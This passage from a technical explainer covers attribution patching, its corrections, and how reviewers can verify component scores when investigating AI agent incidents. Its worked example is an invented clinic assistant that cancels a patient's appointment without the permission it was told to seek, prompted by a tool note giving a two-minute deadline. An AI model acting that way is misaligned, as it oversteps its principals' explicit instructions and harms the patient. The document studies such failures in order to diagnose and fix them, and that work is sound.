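*EAP-GP* (2025) adapts the path instead of following a straight line, to reduce the effect of saturation. Zhang and Wang list it among the methods that improve circuit discovery, but don't compare it with their own correction.

### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a different multiplier, the propagation coefficient ρ:

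estimated effect = (a₁ − a₀) · ρ

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's output in terms of its inputs. The technique works backwards from the metric, dividing each layer's total relevance among that layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions, and is designed to keep the total constant across layers.

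In practice, developers run an ordinary backward pass but treat part of each nonlinear step as a constant:

- In a normalisation step, they fix the scale at its base value.
- GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They fix Φ(z), which then takes the place of the slope.
- In an attention head, they fix the attention weights.
- In a gated MLP, they halve the gradient of the product.

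The compute is the same as for attribution patching.

The GELU rule is exact when a patch sets a neuron's input to zero, but it still gives almost no score to a neuron that is off in the base run. If a patch lowers the input from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.95. The rule predicts this fall exactly, while the ordinary slope predicts a fall of 2.17. If a patch raises the input from −3 to 2, the output rises by 1.96, but the rule predicts a rise of only 0.007.

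Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of name sentences in eight models, the largest being Qwen2-7B. They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. For the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching also improved the correlation by a large amount for the residual stream, but by less for attention outputs.

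A few extreme estimates can bring a correlation close to zero even if the others are accurate. They probably come from the first MLP, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable in GPT-2 Small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show that relevance patching agrees with activation patching much better than attribution patching does at that layer.

The corrections help most with components that are few enough for a reviewer to patch exactly. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so patching each MLP layer at each of 20 positions takes 720 forward passes. An approximation is more useful for heads, neurons and latents, which are far more numerous.

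Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested latents in one small model, Pythia-70M. Their circuits for subject–verb agreement preserved about as much of the model's performance as circuits built using integrated gradients with ten steps. Around 100 latents accounted for most of the performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

The attention rule has a serious drawback for incident reviews. It fixes the attention weights, which gives every query and key a score of zero and leaves out the effects that earlier components have by redirecting attention. If an agent went wrong because a head attended to the wrong tool result, relevance patching would miss the cause. This may not matter much for most patches, since freezing attention removed only a tenth of the summed effect in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests on the residual stream.

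### Better circuits, worse scores for single heads

Edin and colleagues also change the backward pass without adding passes. Their full method combines the changes to softmax, normalisation and products, but still lets gradients reach queries and keys. They used it in edge attribution patching and report the best results so far on the circuit part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which includes models up to Llama-3.1-8B.

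Zhang and Wang found that the same method was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when they scored attention heads one at a time. The error for the five most important heads rose from 18.1 to 54.7 per cent on the name sentences in GPT-2 Small, and from 60.8 to 89.5 per cent on factual completion in Gemma-2-9B. The exception was the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, where the error fell from 44.1 to 41.4 per cent.

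Both results can be true because the tests measure different effects. The benchmark patches every edge outside the circuit at the same time, so a good method should give high scores to components that matter jointly. Zhang and Wang patch one head at a time. Suppose either of two heads can cause a refusal, and patching both changes the metric by −5. A method that gives each head a score of −2.5 will correctly put both in the circuit. But patching either head alone has no effect, so both scores would be errors in Zhang and Wang's test.

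The benchmark also uses only the order of the scores. If a method halved every score, it would find the same circuit, but its error in Zhang and Wang's test could be large. This can't be the whole explanation, because the order changed too. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, the top five heads that attribution patching estimated for each prompt included 46 per cent of the true top five, compared with 24 per cent for Edin and colleagues' method.

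The comparison also calls for caution, because Zhang and Wang may not have tested the full method. They describe implementing the change to the softmax but don't mention the changes to normalisation and products. In another of their tests, on Pythia-410M, the method reduced the typical error across attention heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent, so it might improve the estimates for most heads and still do badly on the five with the largest effects.

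### Adding the curvature

Second-order correction adds the next term of the Taylor series. Let δ be the change in activation, a₁ − a₀, and g the gradient at the base value:

estimated effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. It gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes with each entry of the activation. The formula only needs the product Hδ, so the software doesn't have to calculate the whole matrix. It computes g · δ, a single number, and then runs a second backward pass to get that number's gradient, which is Hδ.

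In the two-component model, the second derivative is 0.2 everywhere. The correction adds ½ × 0.2 × (−1)² = 0.1 to A's estimate of −1.6, and ½ × 0.2 × (−4)² = 1.6 to B's estimate of −6.4. The results, −1.5 and −4.8, are exact because the metric has no terms above second order.

For real metrics, the formula leaves an error that grows with the cube of the path's length. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the path into K equal steps and reapply the formula at the start of each step. If the metric is smooth, this reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². The table gives the errors they report for the five most important heads.

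| Error (%) | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

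The correction works very well on the name sentences in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches that move the activations too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. Five steps bring the error down to only slightly below that of plain attribution patching.

The factual results are odd because integrated gradients for one head at a time and the second-order method both stop at almost the same large error for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-410M. Both should approach the true effect, the first as the number of points grows and the second as the number of steps grows. More points didn't help on the name sentences in Pythia-410M either, where the error rose slightly from 17.3 per cent with 10 points to 18.5 per cent with 35.

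Curvature probably isn't the cause of the remaining error if two methods that should both converge on the true effects agree with each other but not with the measured effects. The code that measured the effects might have patched something slightly different from what the gradients approximate, such as different token positions. Zhang and Wang don't discuss this possibility. Until someone explains the gap, the high errors on factual completion are weaker evidence against attribution patching than they seem.

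The correction changes the sizes of the estimates more than their ranking. In Zhang and Wang's tests, one step altered the rank correlation by less than 0.02. But it raised the estimate for L4H11, the head in GPT-2 Small that attribution patching had underestimated, from 0.17 to 0.40, and moved the head from 27th to 12th in the ranking.

A single step isn't enough for saturated attention. For the key whose score falls from 7 to −1, the true change is −0.730, but one step only moves the estimate from −0.007 to −0.036, because the curve's slope and curvature are both tiny at 7. Five steps give −0.76, since the later ones start on the steep part of the curve.

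### One product for all components, or one each?

Zhang and Wang say that the second-order correction scales well because one Hessian-vector product covers every component. They multiply the Hessian by a single vector of all the activation changes, then read off each component's part of the result.

The joint product doesn't give each component's own correction. In the two-component model, it corrects A's estimate to −1.1 and B's to −4.4, the same shares of the joint effect that integrated gradients gives when both components move together. A's correction includes how A's gradient changes when B moves, which is irrelevant to patching A alone.

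*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measured how large these interactions are in Qwen3-8B on the name sentences. Among 32 heads, the combined interaction terms were typically 5.8 times as large as a head's own curvature. With all 1,152 heads, they were 77 times as large. A single joint product would therefore be almost useless for estimating the curvature of any one head.

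Correcting the effects of single patches requires a separate product for each component. Zhang and colleagues found that one product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because they could run the patches in batches. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, correcting 256 neurons with five second-order steps took 169 seconds on the name sentences. Patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds and left no error.

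Zhang and Wang describe their method as the only second-order correction feasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more. That comparison leaves out activation patching, which they had already run on every head in the same models to calculate the errors. The second-order correction for single components is useful for studying why attribution patching fails, but given these timings, a reviewer should patch the component instead.

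### A score for unreliable estimates

The correction also gives a warning sign. If it is large compared with the original estimate, the slope is changing quickly and the estimate is suspect. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, which is high for unreliable estimates:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

For the saturated key, the correction is −0.029 and the estimate is −0.007, so R is about 4. R correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, even though the correction recovers little of the effect. R would not flag two keys that compensate for each other, because the estimated effect of patching either one alone is already right.

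Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identified estimates with a relative error above 50 per cent, using 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40 per cent of the components, including 89 per cent of those with errors this large. Only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates had such errors. These figures imply that about 16 per cent of all the estimates had large errors, compared with only 3 per cent of the unflagged ones, so the score is better at ruling out large errors than at confirming them.

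Zhang and Wang propose calculating the score for every component and correcting only the flagged ones. They report that this achieves 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the compute on the name sentences in GPT-2 Small, using a threshold of 0.1.

But the numerator of R is the correction itself, so calculating R for a component already includes computing its correction. Correcting only the flagged components therefore saves no computation. Zhang and Wang don't say whether the 28 per cent includes the scoring.

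One of their other timings appears to leave out the time needed to work out which edges to flag. For the edges of GPT-2, attribution patching took 1.6 seconds and the full correction took 5.8. They estimate a time of 1.9 seconds if only the 7 per cent of edges that the score flags are corrected. That is almost exactly 1.6 seconds plus 7 per cent of the extra 4.2 seconds that the full correction takes.

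The score could still save compute if it carried over from one run to another. A developer with thousands of similar incidents could calculate it on a few and reuse the list of unreliable components for the rest. Zhang and colleagues did something similar, using 50 prompts to learn which heads had large errors and then verifying those heads on new prompts. They randomly reversed the sign of each component's change before taking the joint product, so that the interactions tend to cancel over many products.

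For an analysis of 10,000 factual prompts with 128 heads verified on each, this correction reduced the error by 31 to 35 per cent compared with using the same compute to verify the largest estimates. On the name sentences in Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 heads verified on each prompt, it raised the error by 39 per cent. These figures are extrapolated from tests on 100 prompts. In analyses of only 100 prompts, ordinary verification was always the better use of compute.

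### Learning from a few exact measurements

An exact patch measures a component's true effect, which also shows the error in its gradient estimate. If other components have similar errors, this measurement can improve their estimates without further exact patches. Zhang and colleagues call this approach Guided-AP.

For a single prompt, they patch 256 neurons in a layer exactly. Of these, 64 are a pilot sample, drawn evenly from eight groups that run from the smallest estimates to the largest. The other 192 are the neurons with the largest remaining estimates. Every unmeasured neuron then gets the same adjustment:

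corrected estimate = estimate + median of (true effect − estimate) in the pilot sample

The median works because errors on one prompt often have the same sign. In 43 to 51 per cent of the cases examined in Gemma-2-9B, at least three-quarters of the errors did. But the pilot has to be representative. Taking the median from the 256 largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it on two tasks in Gemma-2-9B.

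The representative pilot gave a lower average error than spending the same time verifying the largest estimates, by 17 to 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 14 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Each layer took one to seven seconds.

This correction makes little difference to an incident review. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order, though it can change whether a small effect counts as positive or negative. With or without the correction, the method found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The errors were also small to begin with. In a subset of the name sentences, the correction lowered the total error from 1.5 per cent of the total true effect to 1.0 per cent. It would help a developer who wants to add up thousands of small effects, but it is far too small to fix a near-zero estimate for a saturated key with a large effect.

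The version for recurring incidents is more promising. If the same head is misjudged in a similar way on many prompts, a developer can measure its error on a few of them and correct its average score on the rest:

corrected average = average estimate + average error on the measured prompts

In new work with Zheng, Zhang and Wang tested this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements spread over 50 prompts, then used them to correct the averages over 100 new prompts without patching those prompts. On factual completion, the correction reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent. The measurements covered only 13 to 18 per cent of the heads, so most of the total error must have come from a small group of heads.

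On the name sentences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same procedure raised the error by 52 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large. If a head's estimate is too high on those prompts but about right on the others, subtracting the measured error makes the average too low. Choosing the prompts for each head at random should avoid this bias, but would require more measurements on heads that don't matter. On subject–verb agreement, they couldn't establish a benefit.

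Where the correction helped, it took an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as its measurements required. A provider with thousands of similar over-refusals could reach that number, but someone investigating an unusual agent failure could not. The correction also applies only to the average effect over a type of incident, so it doesn't show whether an attention head mattered in a particular run.

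The table compares the corrections. S is the number of points in integrated gradients, K is the number of second-order steps, and L is the number of layers. Without a correction, attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

| Method | Passes for one pair of runs | Failure it addresses | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax repair for queries and keys | 2 forward and 1 backward, plus less than 2 forward-pass equivalents | Saturated attention, for the queries and keys themselves | Pythia-12B |
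| GradDrop | 2 forward and 1 backward, plus about (L + 1)/2 backward | Effects that nearly cancel | Pythia-12B |
| Integrated gradients, all together | 2 + S forward and S backward | Curvature and saturation, for joint effects | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Integrated gradients, one at a time | S forward and S backward per component | Curvature and saturation, for single patches | Qwen3-32B (selected neurons) |
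| Midpoint gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward per layer and position | Curvature | Six small models |
| Relevance patching | 2 forward and 1 backward | Errors from normalisation, activation functions and gates | Qwen2-7B |
| Edin and colleagues' method | 2 forward and 1 backward | Interactions, including attention self-repair | Llama-3.1-8B (circuits), Gemma-2-9B (input tokens) |
| Second-order correction, one at a time | K forward and 2K backward per component | Curvature, and saturation if K is large enough | Qwen3-32B (selected neurons) |
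| Guided correction | 2 forward and 1 backward, plus 1 forward per exact measurement | Errors shared by many components or repeated across prompts | Qwen3-32B (single prompts), Qwen3-8B (averages) |

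## How should a routine incident review use and check the scores?

A reviewer should use attribution scores to choose which components to test. Some high scores are wrong, and some components with large effects score too low to be chosen. A review that allows for both kinds of error has five steps.

1. Choose the reference runs, the metric and the number of components to test before looking at any scores.
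2. Screen all the components with attribution patching, using each run in turn as the base.
3. Measure the highest-ranked components with activation patching.
4. Put an upper limit on the effect of any component the list has missed.
5. Rerun the case with the suspected circumstance changed, and see whether the behaviour changes.

The following incident and its numbers are invented. A clinic uses an AI assistant to book appointments and has instructed it to ask patients before cancelling anything. A patient with an appointment on Thursday asks for an earlier one. The calendar tool finds a slot and adds the note "This slot expires in two minutes." The assistant cancels the Thursday appointment and books the new slot without asking.

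### Choose the comparison before seeing the scores

The reviewer replaces "minutes" with "days", finds that the assistant now asks first, and uses this run as the reference. The metric is the logit of the token that opens a tool call minus the logit of "Would", which opens the question to the patient. It is +3 in the incident run and −5 in the reference run, so the gap from incident to reference is −8.

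Different reference runs produce different rankings, so a reviewer who has seen several rankings can pick the comparison that best supports a favourite theory, perhaps without noticing.

The reviewer may have to try several edits before the assistant behaves normally. This is fine if the reviewer chooses between them based on the model's replies, not the scores, and records the edits that failed. If the assistant still cancels after the reviewer changes the patient's name, the name probably didn't matter.

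For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing as little as possible, because a small change narrows down what each component responds to. A small change also keeps activation differences small, which makes the linear estimate more accurate.

### Screen and verify in both directions

Suppose the model has 40 layers of 32 heads, and the transcript up to the assistant's decision is 1,500 tokens long. The word "minutes" is token 1,381, so the two runs can differ only at the last 120 positions. The reviewer scores every head's query, key, value and output at those positions, for a total of 614,400 components. To save time, the reviewer leaves out MLP neurons, which would add many more.

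Patching reference values into the incident run tests whether a component was necessary for the cancellation, given everything else in that run. Patching incident values into the reference run tests whether a component is sufficient to cause a cancellation. A component can pass one test and fail the other, and saturation can make one direction miss a component that the other detects. With the softmax repair, screening in both directions takes less compute than ten forward passes.

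The reviewer takes the top 50 components from each direction. Twenty are on both lists, which leaves 80 to test. Patching all 80 in both directions takes 160 forward passes.

- Resetting the output of head 24.5 at the last token lowers the incident run's metric by 2.4, which is 30 per cent of the gap. The opposite patch raises the reference run's metric by 2.0.
- Resetting the key of head 17.2 at "minutes" lowers the metric by 1.2.
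- Head 30.9 had an estimated effect of −1.1, but patching it changes the metric by less than 0.1 in either direction.
- Resetting head 26.1 or head 27.8 in the incident run has no effect. Adding either head's incident value to the reference run raises the metric by 1.9.

We would expect the last result if either head alone can push the assistant towards cancelling, so the reviewer resets both heads together in the incident run. The metric falls by 1.7.

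There is no standard number of components to test. Zhang and colleagues measured how many neurons they had to patch in each layer of Gemma-2-9B, starting with the largest estimates, before the total error fell to 1 per cent of the total effect. They needed 32 out of 14,336 for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for the name sentences and 5,664 for factual completion. A reviewer of an unfamiliar incident won't know in advance which of these tasks it resembles.

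### Why an unlisted component is not cleared

Verification finds false positives but not false negatives, because the reviewer never patches a component whose estimate is tiny.

The reviewer could find that all 80 estimates are accurate and still have missed a saturated key, because the components with the largest estimates aren't a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues used the errors in the largest estimates to correct the rest, they usually made the estimates worse.

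Such misses seem to be uncommon. Kramár and colleagues compared the compute needed to find all of the most important components with the compute needed to find 90 per cent of them, and concluded from the difference that their corrected method missed only a small minority. An unlisted component is therefore probably unimportant, but the reviewer has not confirmed this by measuring it.

Reviewers can add some components to the list based on warning signs. L4H11, the head in GPT-2 Small that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th, had a reliability score of 1.32 in Zhang and Wang's tests, well above the 0.3 threshold they used to flag unreliable estimates. Calculating that score for every component takes more compute than patching them all, so a routine review would need a list of unreliable components from earlier incidents. Comparing the estimates from the two patching directions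 takes almost no extra compute, but it misses components whose effects are hidden by saturation in both directions.

### Put a limit on what the list missed

Kramár and colleagues devised a check that covers all the unlisted components without patching them one at a time. The reviewer picks a random subset of them, patches the whole subset in one forward pass and records the change in the metric. After repeating this many times with new subsets, the reviewer calculates for each component n:

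estimated effect(n) = average change when the subset includes n − average change when it doesn't

The other components in the subsets vary at random, so over many subsets their effects should be about the same in both averages. One set of patched runs therefore gives an estimate for every component. These estimates don't use gradients, so saturation doesn't bias them.

Suppose each subset contains 1 per cent of the unlisted components in the clinic example, or about 6,100, and the reviewer patches 4,000 subsets. Each component is then in about 40 of them. The key of head 20.3 at the full stop after "minutes" had an estimated effect of only −0.03 in the screening. The metric changes by −0.75 on average when the subset includes this key and by −0.15 when it doesn't, so the new estimate is the difference, −0.60.

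This estimate contains random error. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, the standard error of the difference is

0.2 × √(1/40 + 1/3,960) = 0.032

To get an upper limit, Kramár and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose groups can differ in size and spread. They test the hypothesis that the effect is at least some threshold θ, rather than the usual null hypothesis that it is zero. The upper limit is the smallest θ that the test rejects. At 99 per cent confidence, this is about 2.4 standard errors above the size of the estimate, so the limit for this key is 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68.

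The limit for the whole unlisted group is the highest limit for any component in it. The reviewer doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. Testing 600,000 hypotheses normally produces thousands of false alarms, but here a false alarm about a harmless component can only raise the limit. A low limit does require many subsets. With so many components, chance alone will produce a difference of about five standard errors, or 0.16, and adding the margin of 0.08 gives a limit of 0.24. Halving this limit would take four times as many subsets.

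The check also shows which component sets the limit. The reviewer patches the key of head 20.3 on its own, measures an effect of −0.6 and adds it to the verified list. The limit for the remaining components falls to 0.24, or 3 per cent of the gap.

In tests on Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues applied the check to components outside the top 1,024. In one case, it found the largest miss fairly early. In another, there was no large miss, and the limit kept falling as they added samples.

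### What the limit assumes

The calculation assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up. If they interact, the estimate for a component is off by its total interaction with the others times the proportion of components in each subset. Kramár and colleagues tried subsets of 1 and 3 per cent, after finding that larger ones consistently did worse.

Suppose two unlisted heads can each cause the cancellation alone, and resetting both would change the metric by −5. Resetting only one has no effect, so the whole −5 is an interaction. With subsets of 1 per cent, the estimate for each head is 0.01 × −5 = −0.05, much smaller in size than the limit of 0.24. The limit is still correct, because it applies to patching one component at a time, but a pair of unlisted heads could still be responsible for most of the behaviour. Running some of the subsets at 3 per cent would give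 a hint of this, since the estimates for these heads would triple to −0.15 while an effect without interactions would stay the same. With 4,000 subsets, though, a change of 0.1 in two heads would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The t-test also assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed. This looked reasonable in the data Kramár and colleagues inspected, but they suggest that a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the measurements, may be more reliable.

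### Why the check is cheaper over many pairs

For the clinic incident, the check takes 4,000 patched runs, compared with 160 for verification, so a reviewer would only run the check for a serious case.

The subset check adds proportionally less computation when a provider investigates 10,000 similar incidents than when it investigates one. Verifying 50 components on every pair takes 500,000 forward passes. The subset check only needs averages, so it can use a different pair for each subset, and the number of passes doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs. The provider may need more subsets than for a single pair, since differences between incidents add to the random variation, but even 20,000 subsets would add only 4 per cent.

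The result then applies only to the average over all the incidents, so a reviewer can't use the limit for the class to rule out a component in any single incident.

### Test the explanation on behaviour

The components found so far suggest that the assistant cancelled because of the deadline. The reviewer can test all five together by resetting them in one pass, which lowers the metric by 5.2. This is 65 per cent of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from neurons and many small effects. The separate effects add up to 5.9, but head 17.2 acts partly through the later heads, so this sum counts some of its influence twice.

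None of this shows what the assistant would do over a whole reply, because the metric covers only the first token. The assistant could open a tool call and then do something harmless. The reviewer therefore needs to let the model write complete replies and count how often it cancels without asking. Heimersheim and Nanda consider yes-or-no metrics a good fit for confirming a result, because the behaviour itself is what matters at that point.

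The reviewer chose the version with "days" because it made the assistant behave normally, so rerunning it isn't enough. A fair test uses new wording and checks the effect of the deadline separately from the effect of the word "minutes".

| Note from the calendar tool | Cancellations without asking, out of 50 replies |
|---|---|
| "This slot expires in two minutes." | 47 |
| "This slot expires in two days." | 0 |
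| "This slot closes at 14:02." (The time is 14:00.) | 41 |
| "This visit lasts two minutes." | 1 |

These results support the deadline explanation, since the assistant usually cancels when the deadline appears as a clock time and rarely does when "two minutes" describes something else. A result of zero out of 50 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

If the clock time had produced no cancellations, the reviewer would have had to drop the deadline explanation, even though the patching results would still be correct for the original pair. The scores only identify components, so the reviewer has to separately test any claim about what those components respond to.

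### What each result entitles the reviewer to write

| Result | Example | Sentence for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Output of head 24.5 | "Replacing this head's output with its value from the reference run lowered the lean towards cancelling by 2.4, or 30 per cent of the difference between the runs." |
| High estimate, no measured effect | Head 30.9 | "Patching this head alone had almost no effect on this pair of runs." |
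| Flagged but not patched | Key of head 20.3, before the reviewer patched it | "The estimate for this key may be wrong, and we have not measured its effect." |
| Directions disagree | Heads 26.1 and 27.8 | "Either head can push the reference run towards cancelling, but resetting one alone does not change the incident run. Resetting both lowers the metric by 1.7." |
| Unlisted, no subset check | Any other attention component | "We did not measure this component." |
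| Unlisted, after the subset check | Any other attention component | "With 99 per cent confidence, patching any one of these components changes the metric by less than 0.24, if effects roughly add up." |

The table doesn't support the claim that head 30.9 was not involved, because another head might have taken over when the reviewer patched head 30.9. Without testing heads 26.1 and 27.8 together, the reviewer could have reported only that their results were consistent with redundancy, not that the two heads back each other up.

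A short report on the incident might read: "The assistant cancelled an appointment without permission after a tool reported that a slot would expire in two minutes. In reruns it did this in 47 of 50 replies, and in none of 50 when the deadline was two days away. Five attention components account for about 65 per cent of the difference between the two runs at the first token of the reply. We did not examine MLP neurons. We do not know whether the same components are responsible in other incidents."

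The report shouldn't call head 24.5 an "urgency head" or say that the assistant panicked. The reviewer tested that head on one pair of prompts, and the head may respond to many things besides deadlines.

### Why incidents are harder than test sentences

The clinic incident is an easy case because changing one word restored the normal behaviour. Researchers choose prompt pairs in which a small change has this kind of effect. A monitoring system flags runs because they are unlike the model's usual work, so a small change is less likely to restore normal behaviour in them.

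The linear estimate becomes less accurate as the difference between the runs grows. The error grows with the square of the distance a patch moves an activation, so the error as a percentage of the estimate grows in proportion to that distance. If a one-word edit gives a 10 per cent error, a reference run that differs five times as much gives a 50 per cent error at the same curvature. Larger moves are also more likely to cross from a flat part of a softmax to a steep one, and this rule no longer holds when they do.

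Zhang and Wang's experiments show that even a correction for curvature can leave most of the error when activation differences are large. Their second-order method usually removed 78 to 90 per cent of the error in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-1B across three ways of altering the input. In one Pythia-1B run with unusually large activation differences, it removed only 12 per cent.

The size of the activation difference between runs isn't a reliable guide to a score's accuracy across models. The typical difference was 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.73 in GPT-2 Small, yet Gemma's error for the top five heads was slightly lower on the name sentences. A reviewer can use the size of the difference to compare two reference runs for the same incident, but not to decide whether a score is trustworthy in general. Kramár and colleagues' test on unrelated snippets suggests that comparing very different runs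 can still be useful.

When an incident differs from normal work in several ways, the reviewer can remove the differences one at a time. Suppose the clinic transcript had also included an angry patient and a failed booking. The reviewer could remove the anger, then the failed booking, then the deadline, and calculate the metric after each change, using one forward pass per version. If most of the fall in the metric comes from one change, the versions just before and after it make the best pair. If the metric falls a little each time, no single circumstance explains the incident, and the reviewer should screen each neighbouring pair separately. The order of the changes can affect the result, because the deadline might matter only when the patient is angry.

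### One-off incidents and recurring problems

In a one-off incident, the reviewer has one chance to spot each component, so it makes sense to add GradDrop to the screening and test more components. The conclusions apply to that run and the variants the reviewer has tested.

When a problem recurs, the reviewer can choose the components using half the incidents and measure their effects on the other half. This guards against a list that only fits quirks of the first half. If the split is random, the reviewer can also estimate a component's average effect in incidents of this kind, which is impossible from a single run.

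In an example from GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error in the estimates, and that a component's error tended to be similar from one prompt to the next. Averaging over more incidents therefore leaves much of the error in place. If a key is saturated whenever the assistant sees a deadline, attribution patching will underestimate its effect in all 10,000 incidents. The reviewer still needs to verify components on a sample of the incidents and run the subset check.

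The incidents also have to have similar causes. A label such as "acted without permission" could cover cases in which the assistant never took account of the instruction and cases in which a deadline outweighed it. Averaging the scores from both kinds of case would produce a list of components that describes neither. Before combining the scores, the reviewer can verify the same few dozen components on 20 incidents and check whether their effects are similar across incidents.

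If an incident happened only once, a reviewer can sometimes create a small class of similar cases by writing variants that still trigger the behaviour. Twenty versions of the calendar note would give 20 pairs, but the results would only cover situations the reviewer had thought of.

### Why not just edit the prompt?

Someone could object that the most useful finding in the clinic example came from the table of reruns. The clinic can act on that finding without knowing about head 24.5, by removing the countdown from the calendar's messages or making the tool refuse cancellations without the patient's consent. Anyone with API access to the model could have run the same test, without weights, gradients or matching tokens. The test also measures behaviour over a whole reply, so it doesn't depend on a linear estimate or on the choice of first token.

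This objection is right about most incidents. Changing a circumstance and sampling new replies is a more direct test of whether it mattered than any score for an internal component. A reviewer with no theory about which circumstance mattered can search for it by deleting or rewriting one part of the transcript at a time.

Rerunning doesn't show how the circumstance leads to the behaviour inside the model. Different triggers, such as a deadline and an angry patient, might act through the same few heads. If so, rewriting the calendar notes wouldn't fix the underlying problem, and a developer would do better to change the model. After retraining, the developer could patch those heads again to see whether the deadline still acts through them, or whether other components now counteract it. The replies alone wouldn't show which had happened if the assistant behaved well in both cases.

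Prompt edits are also hard to test when the behaviour is rare. If the assistant cancels without asking once in 1,000 replies, a reviewer would need about 3,000 replies with no such cancellation to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that an edit had brought the rate below that. A reviewer who can get the model's probabilities for a given text can instead replay the logged reply after each edited prompt and see how its log-probability changes. This takes less compute, with one forward pass per edit, and doesn't require activations, but an edit might make the logged wording less likely without making the behaviour less likely.

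The two approaches differ less in compute than one might expect. Two hundred replies of 150 tokens come to 30,000 tokens. The 160 verification runs each recompute at most the last 120 positions, for a total of up to 19,200 tokens. The subset check takes up to 480,000 tokens. The main requirements for screening and verification are access to the weights, a working replay, and the time of someone who can interpret the results.

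A routine review should start by editing and resampling. For a minor incident, it can stop there if one edit removes the behaviour and the developer can fix the problem outside the model. Attribution patching becomes worthwhile when the same behaviour keeps returning under different circumstances, when no edit isolates the cause, or when the developer plans to change the model and wants to check what changed inside it. The subset check is easy to justify for a recurring class of incidents because it uses little of the total compute. For a one-off incident, it is worthwhile only if the incident was serious and the conclusion depends on there being no other large contributor.

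If a developer only wants to sort thousands of flagged runs into groups for people to read, it may be reasonable to use the scores without verifying them. Kramár and colleagues accept this when neither false positives nor false negatives matter much. A badly sorted run wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, but an unverified score in an incident report could lead the developer to fix the wrong part of the model.
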